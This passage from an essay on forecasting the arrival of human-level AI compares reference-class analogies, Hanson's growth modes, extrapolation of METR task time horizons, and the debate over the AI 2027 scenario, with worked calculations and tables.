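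His final estimate gives each of the three ways of counting an initial weight of 30 percent and keeps 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights by how much probability each version gave to the failures up to 2020, which is Bayesian model averaging with the absence of AGI as the only data. This gives an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. His cautious settings give 1 percent by 2036 and 5 percent by 2100, and his aggressive settings give 18 and 35 percent.

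### Two successes in 88 years

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks team simplified Davidson's method enough to work by hand. Their illustrative reference class contains three ambitious projects. Nuclear energy took about 8 years of serious effort, the internet took about 30, and researchers had sought a cure for cancer for about 50 without success. That makes two successes in 88 project-years, or a base rate of about 2.3 percent a year.

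If $Y$ is the number of years since serious work on HLMI began, the chance of success in a given year is

$$P = \frac{1}{Y + m}.$$

The team set $m$ so that a forecaster at the start would have given even odds of success within the time the base rate implies. That time is 44 years here, so $m$ is 44. Counting from 1956, $Y$ is 66 in 2022, and the chance of success in that year is 1 in 110, or about 0.9 percent.

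To get a timeline, suppose that nobody has built HLMI by the end of 2026, when $Y$ is 70. The chance of failure is 114/115 in 2027, 115/116 in 2028, and so on up to 137/138 in 2050. The product of these fractions is 114/138, because the other terms cancel. The chance of success in those 24 years is therefore 24/138, or about 17 percent. At a constant 2.3 percent a year it would be about 42 percent, so accounting for the 70 years of failure cuts the estimate by more than half.

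The median date under this rule is 2140. In 1956 it would have been 2000, and each further year of failure moves it two years later. Under Platt's law, the date is always thirty years away, so it moves one year later each year.

The team's other reference class consists of events that transformed human work and civilization, and it has only two members, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. The team counted doublings of the world economy instead of years, because the hundreds of thousands of years before farming would otherwise dominate the count. They assumed about six doublings before the Agricultural Revolution and eight between the two revolutions. Two events in 14 doublings give a rate of about 14 percent per doubling, or roughly 0.7 percent a year if the economy grows by 3 percent a year. With the count starting in 1840, after the Industrial Revolution, $m$ is 143. The chance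 for 2022 is about 0.3 percent, and the chance for 2027 to 2050 is 24/353, or about 7 percent.

### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already treated the two revolutions as a pattern that might repeat. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He described history as a succession of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. To join an old mode with output $x$ to a new one with output $y$, his preferred model uses

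$$W = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a},$$

where $W$ is world output. A large $a$ makes the switch abrupt, as when farming displaced hunting, and an $a$ near zero makes it gradual. The best fit has these modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

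The fit gives industry a late date because the transition it models is very gradual. When Hanson wrote, world output was still doubling only about every 15 years, because the old mode was still slowing overall growth.

Hunting and farming each ended after roughly eight doublings. If industry had followed either precedent exactly, a faster mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's simpler model, which adds exponential curves together, gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode the present one resembles. He also found that, with data only up to 1900, his preferred model would have shown industry becoming dominant in 2060, forty years later than with the full data, though the estimated doubling time hardly changed. He concluded that such models are less reliable about timing than about growth rates. Even the growth rates depend on the fit. In his 1998 email announcing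 the idea, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years, while the preferred model in the revised paper puts it at about two weeks.

The phase-transition model that Epoch AI reviewed turns Hanson's history into a probability. It treats the number of doublings in a mode as a random draw from a distribution that the forecaster must partly guess. In the version with an exponential distribution, the two completed modes lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and the present one has lasted about 10 so far, for a total of 26.4. The chance that the present mode survives another $k$ doublings is then

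$$\left(\frac{26.4}{26.4 + k}\right)^2.$$

This gives about a 14 percent chance of a transition within two doublings, or about 47 years at 3 percent growth. The median wait is 11 doublings, more than 250 years. With a Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional very long modes, the chance within two doublings falls to about 5 percent and the median wait rises to about 175 doublings. No physical economy could grow that much, which is a good reason to prefer the exponential version, but two completed modes are too few to decide between the two distributions. As Epoch AI points out, the forecaster also has to judge whether AI will cause the next transition or soon follow it, and the history of farming and industry is no help with that.

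The modes are open to dispute. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky agrees that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution, but notes that continuous acceleration could explain this as well as a new mode could. Hanson did test a continuous acceleration curve, which reached infinite output in 2004 and fitted worse than his own models, with an average error of 10 percent against less than 2 percent. But his models had more adjustable numbers, so they could be expected to fit somewhat better.

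### Counting doublings of compute

A year of AI research in 1975 used far less compute than a year does now. If hardware progress is the main driver of algorithmic progress, compute is a better measure than years of how hard people have tried. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks model repeats its calculations with doublings of compute in place of years.

Davidson's figures make it possible to count the doublings. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude, and spending on the largest system rose from an assumed \$1 to \$4.6 million for GPT-3. Together these make about 59 doublings. Growth of 3.6-fold a year since then adds another 11, for a total of 70, which happens to equal the number of years since 1956. Suppose also that one doubling brings AI as much progress as one year brought the nuclear, internet and cancer projects. The formula then stays the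 same, but the forecast for 2050 depends on what happens to compute:

| Compute from 2027 to 2050 | Doublings | Chance of HLMI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.6-fold a year, then stops in 2032 | 10 | 8% |
| Doubles every year | 24 | 17% |
| Grows 3.6-fold a year throughout | 44 | 28% |

The last row requires compute to grow about 18 trillion-fold, which is hard to believe. In the table, counting in compute makes the forecast earlier while compute grows quickly and much later if growth stops. It also makes the analogies depend on the same compute projections that gears-level models use.

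Counting in doublings instead of years changes the estimate more for the agricultural and industrial revolutions. At 14 percent per doubling, a forecaster would expect the next transformation after about seven doublings, but compute has already doubled 70 times without one. If it doubles another 24 times by 2050, the chance of HLMI by then is 24/101, or about 24 percent, compared with 7 percent when counting in years. The team admitted that comparing doublings of the economy with doublings of compute may look absurd, but argued that each transition depended on growth in its main input. That input was population for farming and the size of the economy for industry, and it may be compute for HLMI.

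The exchange rate between compute and other effort is also a guess. Davidson based one estimate on the AlexNet study that misled Cotra. Total research effort in AI roughly doubled over the seven years in which the study measured a 44-fold efficiency gain, so a doubling of research effort is worth about 5.5 doublings of compute. If algorithms actually improved threefold a year, as later measurements suggest, the figure is about 11. In Davidson's results, raising the figure from 5 to 10 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 13 to 8 percent, assuming that the largest training run costs \$100 billion by then. The correction that moved Cotra's date much earlier therefore moves Davidson's later, because each doubling of compute counts for less as an attempt when researchers achieve more through better methods.

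### Which projects belong on the list

When a reference class has three projects, adding or removing one can change the base rate severalfold. The table shows the recalculated chance of HLMI between 2027 and 2050, with the start date kept at 1956. Its last row adds fusion power, counted as 70 years of effort without success.

| Projects counted | Base rate per year | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
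| Nuclear energy, the internet, a cure for cancer | 2.3% | 17% |
| Without the cure for cancer | 5.3% | 21% |
| Without nuclear energy | 1.3% | 14% |
| With fusion power added | 1.3% | 14% |

The base rate varies fourfold, but the forecast only varies between 14 and 21 percent, because after 70 years the record of failure matters more than the starting estimate. If the count begins in 1956, even a list of only quick successes can't raise the forecast much above 25 percent. But a list of long, fruitless projects can lower it towards zero, so the choice of projects can make the forecast date much later more easily than it can make it much earlier.

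Starting the count in 2000 with the original three projects also gives about 25 percent. A forecaster might reasonably prefer the later date because earlier researchers had too little compute for their failures to be informative. But that argument depends on a belief about what HLMI requires, and an analogy is supposed to work without one. Davidson's compute-based estimate also depends on such a belief, because it relies partly on estimates of the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution, the latter from Cotra.

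The shortage of cases is worse for the two revolutions. The economy doubled between two and ten times before farming, depending on when one dates the start of the human species, and for this reason alone the rate can range from 11 to 20 percent per doubling. The revolutions are also not a random sample of possible transformations, since forecasters know about them because they happened. This kind of calculation can't settle the wider dispute over which reference classes deserve any trust at all.

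### Progress that does not count

The method accounts only for whether the goal has been reached. In 2021 Davidson listed this among its weaknesses. He thought it made near-term forecasts too high, because the best AI systems were plainly far from AGI. He therefore recalculated on the assumption that AGI would not arrive before 2025, which lowered his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent. Much of that drop reflects the shorter time left.

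Those five years have now passed without AGI, so 4.6 percent is roughly what his central settings imply today. Over the same period, the time horizon of AI models kept doubling, but Davidson's calculation would have given the same 4.6 percent even if AI had made no progress after GPT-3, provided that research inputs had grown as he projected. By early 2026, prediction markets and compute-based models had central estimates in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. Those forecasts moved because of evidence that an analogy leaves out.

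A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the framework, objected more basically that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", so its chance of success is meaningless and the method is "useless". Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of independent attempts, but he treats the trials as a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might need. He also tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It made early success much less likely, but after about 50 years its yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of the original model's. This agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain, so someone who could tell that nine of ten steps were finished would get a very different answer.

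The framework also works poorly for forecasters who have an upper limit in mind. Suppose a forecaster is sure AGI needs at least $10^{20}$ FLOP and 90 percent confident that $10^{40}$ would be enough. Because Davidson's distributions have long tails, fitting one to these beliefs puts more than half the probability below $10^{23}$, close to the minimum. He recommends a different distribution for anyone with such a limit in mind, which includes anyone who accepts Cotra's calculation as a soft upper bound.

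Davidson's main defence is that he offers a starting point, to be updated with the evidence he left out. The 17 percent chance of HLMI by 2050 is equivalent to odds of 24 to 114. Raising it to 50 percent requires evidence that is about five times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI as capable as today's had a 90 percent chance of existing by now if HLMI arrives by 2050, and a 30 percent chance otherwise. That threefold difference raises the 17 percent to about 39 percent. The 30 percent is harder to defend than the 90 percent because it depends on how often impressive progress stalls short of the goal.

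This defence limits how a forecaster can use the result. If she has already updated from 17 to 39 percent, averaging the two figures would count the 70 years of failure twice. In its 2023 average, Epoch AI gave Davidson's model and the phase-transition model a combined 44 percent of the weight, alongside models that use the evidence Davidson left out. That treats a starting point as a finished forecast. If the omitted evidence favours early arrival, averaging also gives a later date than updating would.

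## How trend extrapolation produces a date

Trend extrapolation relies almost entirely on how far AI has already come, which analogies ignore. The forecaster chooses a measure of AI progress, a curve that extends it, and a level of the measure that counts as human-level AI. Past measurements narrow the choice of curve but don't settle it, and they don't help in choosing the level. Two forecasters with the same data can therefore predict very different dates.

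### Measuring difficulty in human time

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates, mostly from experts. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

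$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, because the formula gives one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of success on three-hour tasks, but it reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about seven minutes. In this example, a forecaster who wants 80 percent reliability instead of 50 percent would have to wait for $h$ to double two more times.

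A 12-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds on average about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The success rate also varies between tasks of the same length. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about two hours, the model always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem, than like solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which many people could divide up.

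The time a task takes a human is a good predictor of whether an AI agent will complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter account of the same study, suggests that this is because agents often have the skills for individual steps but struggle to string many of them together.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The seven-month doubling time comes from one trend line for the whole of 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) presents new estimates after a revision that enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time depends on the starting year and, for recent models, on the tasks:

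| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so both figures in the first row use the old estimates for them. A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, and 89 days means 17-fold. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which steepened the trend between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the faster growth comes from the change in tasks.

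Other estimates for these years are slower. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. It forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up such a large share of compute spending that companies can't expand it much faster than their total compute. The acceleration may also be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it on three measures that lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

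The doubling time is fairly robust to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with those times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which take about eight months at the seven-month rate. The trend could still be biased if METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, because the long tasks would then be harder than their recorded times suggest. The data to test this are not public.

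Doublings may also not be equal steps for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that starts with GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.6 minutes in 2023, includes this easier range and may overstate later growth. But the easier range can't explain all of the recent growth, because the horizon also rose quickly above it, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, or one doubling every 3.7 months.

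### The newest values

In early 2026, METR's task set started to become too easy to measure the best models precisely. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set had very few long tasks, that the human times for these were often guesses, and that the best models were close to solving the whole set. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent is near or beyond the longest tasks in the set, and a few failures can change the estimate a lot. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

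METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown predicted for 2026 or 2027 had not yet appeared. However, the times people need for the new tasks are mostly estimates, and these longer horizons are hard to compare precisely with the earlier ones.

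### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon is now $H_0$, the target is $H^*$ and each doubling takes $D$ months, the wait is

$$T = D \log_2 (H^*/H_0).$$

If human-level AI corresponds to a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, reaching it from 12 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 52 months from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which gives a date of June 2030. At four months per doubling, it takes 30 months, which gives August 2028. The table shows the dates for other targets, starting values and curves. In its last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

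| Start and target | Doublings | Months at 7 each | Months at 4 each | Months at 4, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours to a work-month | 3.8 | 27 | 15 | 13 |
| 12 hours to a work-year | 7.4 | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| 12 hours to ten work-years | 10.7 | 75 | 43 | 27 |
| 5.3 hours to a work-year | 8.6 | 60 | 34 | 24 |
| 66 hours to a work-year | 4.9 | 34 | 20 | 16 |

At seven months per doubling, the two ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 give dates 26 months apart, slightly more than the 22-month gap between the dates from the two doubling times. The November figures reduce this uncertainty a little. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a work-year in about 20 months, in mid-2028, close to the August 2028 date from the older value.

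The table also shows that the target matters less if progress accelerates. Raising it from one work-year to ten adds 23 months at the slow steady rate, but only five if each doubling takes less time than the last. The choice of curve can therefore matter more than the choice of target, and this was a large part of the best-known dispute about extrapolating AI progress.

### The dispute over AI 2027

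In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the programming work of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers. This is a narrower milestone than human-level AI. One of the two models behind the scenario extrapolated METR's 80 percent horizon. It assigned a 40 to 45 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique later that year, and Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied.

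If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, the horizon after time $t$ is

$$H(t) = H_0 \left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2 / \ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when $t$ reaches $T_0/\alpha$. With the model's central values, a first doubling of 4.5 months and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, this happens after 45 months. titotal pointed out that neither the starting horizon nor the target has any effect on that limit. The model started from 15 minutes. Replacing this with 15 nanoseconds gives the following waits for a work-year, before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

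| Starting horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 219 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that starts 60 billion times further back arrives only 11 months later. A Reddit user who tried the same change in the published simulation found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal also objected that the model treated $\alpha$ as known exactly, even though few inputs affected the result more.

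Some of the evidence offered for acceleration was weak. Lifland and Kokotajlo had argued that AI companies now release models sooner after training them, which would make the trend even steeper. They withdrew the argument after titotal showed that a shrinking delay is a reason to doubt the acceleration, because it bunches release dates together and makes progress look faster than it was. Another argument relied on the faster doublings of 2024 and 2025, which could equally have come from a one-time gain from training models to act as agents.

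They argued that a person who can manage a year-long project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier than earlier ones. titotal doubted this even for people, and more so for language models, which have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that the case gets stronger as horizons grow, and that going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. titotal calculated that, with the median settings, the curve would eventually take the horizon from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. That is hardly enough time to train a new model, so the curve also needs a mechanism that could produce such fast progress.

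It was also unclear from the measurements which kind of curve was right. METR had found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also shoots up to infinity, but this did not rule out milder acceleration. Two accelerating curves that titotal fitted to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, matched it almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

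The dispute over judgment was about the second model, which extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and then added time for the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the real job. titotal complained that the forecasters had set aside the fitted curve for RE-Bench and used their own guesses. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the adjustment because the curve levelled off at a score of 0.5, which they knew was too low, since existing reference solutions already scored 1.0. They accepted that the RE-Bench forecasts didn't fit well with the horizon trend and that the model might be better without that benchmark.

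They also conceded several errors of presentation. A widely shared graph of AI 2027's supposed prediction did not closely represent the model's typical path. The version on the scenario's website also showed one data point at twice its correct value and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look worse when included. The model's "exponential" option was faster than exponential because they had added a speedup from AI's help with research. They awarded titotal \$500 for the corrections.

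They stood by their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, with a probability above 10 percent even for someone who rejected any built-in acceleration. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030. Lifland also said he had tried not to tune the inputs to match his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and that the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

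The critique shows that the model's early dates depended heavily on judgment. In the table above, steady doublings take 58 months and accelerating ones take 34, so the assumed acceleration removes 24 months before any other adjustment. titotal did not show that the assumption of acceleration is false, and the authors were right that a forecaster has to choose some curve. But a forecaster who trusts trends because they rest on measurement has no reason to trust $\alpha$ as much.

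### What level counts

METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over ordinary jobs. It times people who, like freelancers, are new to each task, and an employee who knows the project would finish sooner. The tasks come from a few technical fields and are cleaner than most work, with full instructions and automatic scoring. AI did worse when METR tested messier tasks or judged the results as a whole. In the debate over AI 2027, one commenter proposed year-long software projects as a reasonable cutoff for automated AI research. Another replied that this cutoff requires many assumptions about how far success on well-specified tasks carries over.

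Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own use of AI. According to Faisal, Naam put the 80 percent horizon on real work at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times longer. Those gaps amount to five doublings or slightly more. If horizons on real work double as fast as horizons on METR's tasks, they reach any given level about three years later at seven months per doubling, or 20 months later at four. Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, which would make the delay longer.

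The comparison is rough because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and derived their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Critics also pointed out that an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a quarter of the tasks that employees assign at every length are impossible, no AI can reach 80 percent success at any length. Still, OpenAI reported a difference in the same direction from its own data, and only a very large measurement error could explain away a 33-fold gap.

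METR's November update added a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 still reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". These two verbal grades show progress, but they aren't enough to fit a trend. For this kind of work, a forecaster has to either assume that judgment improves along with the measured skills or guess how far it lags behind them.

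### Revenue and subfields

A forecaster can extrapolate AI revenue instead of performance on test tasks. Suppose that yearly revenue is \$20 billion at the end of 2025 and grows 4.1-fold a year. It reaches \$100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecaster takes this as the date of human-level AI because AI could hardly earn so much unless it did most of the work that people now do. Lowering the target to \$30 trillion makes the date only ten months earlier. The growth rate matters more, since threefold growth a year gives a date of late 2033 and twofold growth gives early 2038.

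Those dates assume that growth never slows. Suppose instead that the logarithm of the growth factor shrinks by a fifth each year, so that revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 3.1-fold in the second and 2.5-fold in the third. Revenue then levels off at about \$23 trillion and never reaches the target. With only the first two or three years of data, a forecaster could hardly tell this path from a temporary dip. Revenue can also lag behind ability when firms are slow to adopt AI, and competition can push prices so low that very capable systems earn little.

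The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project includes another approach, which extrapolates progress in the subfields of AI. If a subfield has covered a share $f$ of the distance to human ability in $y$ years, the remaining wait at a constant pace is $y(1-f)/f$. For example, if five imaginary subfields have covered 80, 65, 50, 40 and 20 percent of the distance in 20 years, their remaining waits are about 5, 11, 20, 30 and 80 years. The forecast is then 20 years if it uses the median subfield and 80 if it uses the slowest.

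The median estimate is too early if the slow subfields cover much of the work that human-level AI has to do. The slowest subfield's estimate is too late if that subfield covers only a small part of the work, or if general methods developed elsewhere speed it up. The result also depends on how the forecaster divides AI into subfields. Splitting the fastest one into three would lower the median from 20 years to 11 without any change in AI.

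The shares are hard to defend. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so someone who says that a subfield is halfway to human ability is judging how difficult the remaining half will be. Time horizons are a firmer basis for comparing domains because they at least share a unit. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different levels. A domain whose horizon is 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or nearly four years at seven months per doubling. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so even if every domain improves at the same rate, the last ones could reach a given horizon many years after software does.

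## The arguments over how much weight each method deserves

The three methods give dates from 2028 to well after 2100, so the final forecast depends heavily on the weights. Much of the case for one set of weights or another comes from two debates that were mainly about how suddenly advanced AI would change the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky held the first on a shared blog in 2008, and Yudkowsky held the second with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in 2021. Hanson noted in 2008 that he and Yudkowsky did not obviously disagree about timing. But both had to explain when a comparison with the past deserves trust, and anyone weighting these methods has to do the same.

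### The case for tested abstractions

Yudkowsky contrasted surface analogies with reasoning about deep causes. Hanson thought this was the wrong contrast, because all reasoning uses abstractions, which leave out some details to emphasize others. Working out how hard a hammer hits requires knowing its length and the mass of its head, while deciding whether it would look good on a wall requires knowing its texture and color. Comparing the hammer with a mask is therefore useful for choosing a decoration but not for estimating the force of a blow. Likewise, comparing AI with farming is useful if they share the features that govern growth, however different they look.

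Hanson gave economists' abstractions a lot of weight because researchers had spent decades testing them. Theories of machine intelligence are easy to invent, and nobody can check them against the arrival of human-level AI until it happens. When companies asked him whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future, he said yes, but told them to test any doubts on many questions that resolve quickly. He wanted theories of AI to pass the same kind of test before anyone relied on them. In *Vet Abstractions*, he wrote that academics challenge new abstractions and often reject them, and that abstractions get less testing in informal discussion outside universities.

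Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory that progress accelerates most when an innovation improves the process that produces innovations. Yudkowsky's examples included sex, writing and science. Hanson inferred that the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with such innovations, and found that perhaps two of five major events in the fossil record did. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and farming more plausibly led to writing than the reverse. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution.

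Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't thought to derive such predictions, and that growth was the wrong thing to measure. His example was a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but uses 10 percent more energy, which can replace the old kind while the total number of wolves falls. He may be right about wolves, but his answer left the two men without an agreed test of the theory.

Research on the planning fallacy also supports the use of analogies. Yudkowsky himself described the evidence in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one experiment, people who specified where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished an average of three days before, so thinking about the details made the forecasts worse.

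This evidence applies only partly to models of AI. The shoppers were predicting their own behaviour, and almost anything they forgot would delay them. A model of AI development can also leave out things that would speed it up. Cotra's biological anchors report was full of causal detail, and its largest known error, too low an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, made its forecast date later.

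The tests Hanson relied on also cover a limited range of cases. His own economic model of machine intelligence used a single number for all labor, as simple growth models usually do, so a hundred times as many researchers had the same effect as researchers who think a hundred times faster. Yudkowsky objected that software managers know these are different, since adding programmers does little to shorten a project. Hanson agreed that a model could treat research labor separately. But economists have no data on researchers who think a hundred times faster, so their past tests cannot show how to model them.

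Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson answered that an imaginary observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. Tested abstractions can therefore fail to predict something unprecedented, although an untested theory might have done no better.

### Events without an agreed reference class

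Yudkowsky's main argument against analogies is that forecasters can't agree on a reference class for a new kind of event, a dispute he called "reference class tennis". One blogger had grouped the expected arrival of self-improving AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which the blogger considered false. That class implies that nothing will happen. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry, which implies that the whole economy will grow faster. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which implies a far more abrupt change than most people expect. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the right precedent.

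Yudkowsky accepted reference classes made up of similar cases. If a student expects to finish an essay eight days early but finished the last three only one or two days early, the record is a better guide than the plan. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, one speaker says that seeing many people sleep for eight hours tells us a lot about how long the next person will sleep, but less about how long a cat will. Plato asks whether every software manager will then claim that his project differs from other projects as much as a cat differs from a human. The first speaker replies that such managers are fools, but he gives a forecaster no way to tell whether she is making the same mistake.

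Yudkowsky's 2010 essay offers a more useful standard, which is that a reference class is reliable when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, and when similar forces are at work in all of them. Human-level AI may meet the first condition for a class that includes nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer, but only because those cases have so little in common. It is also hard to say which forces they share, so the base rate for this class deserves less confidence than one drawn from a single student's past essays.

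Yudkowsky added in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that choosing a reference class requires causal reasoning. Someone might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because of what is known about his biochemistry and the poison. Grouping AI with farming is harder to justify than grouping Socrates with other people, so it requires a reason to think the same causes matter in both, and that reason is a causal model even if nobody has written it down. Hanson replied that people always have to understand new things through abstractions they learned from old ones, and that his came from research on economic growth, not an arbitrary list of events. He later described the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, along which the chains of inference get longer and the abstractions less familiar.

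Hanson's forecasts show how much the choice of reference class matters. His simpler growth model gave 2032 or 2066 for the next economic transition, but in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. The two forecasts are compatible if something other than AI causes the next transition, but a forecaster who defers to Hanson's outside view still has to choose between them.

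People can sometimes forecast well even when they can't agree on a reference class. Some forecasters of elections and wars do, although they also have many classes to choose from. But their questions usually have closer precedents than human-level AI does, and resolve soon enough for them to learn which classes work.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about analogies, his argument does not produce a date for human-level AI. He wrote in 2008 that jumps, bottlenecks and sudden insights would make it impossible to calculate the course of a rapid AI takeoff, and he kept to qualitative predictions. He later attacked the biological anchors report for treating unknown quantities as known. A forecaster who accepts all this should give analogies less weight, but she has no reason to shift that weight to a gears-level model that depends on a guess about the compute required.

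### What the "outside view" includes

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk begins with someone's remark that nobody has ever seen AGI take off, so any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would be much more useful if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

He guessed that only about 20 percent of the uses of "outside view" he encountered involved reference classes. In other cases, people meant that they were deferring to a large group, distrusting an idea because it sounded like science fiction, or adjusting an estimate to correct for a bias. For example, a forecaster who suspects that early dates are fashionable might add ten years to her own, choosing the size of the correction by intuition and ignoring any biases in the other direction. Studies in which reference classes improved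 forecasts are not evidence that such corrections work.

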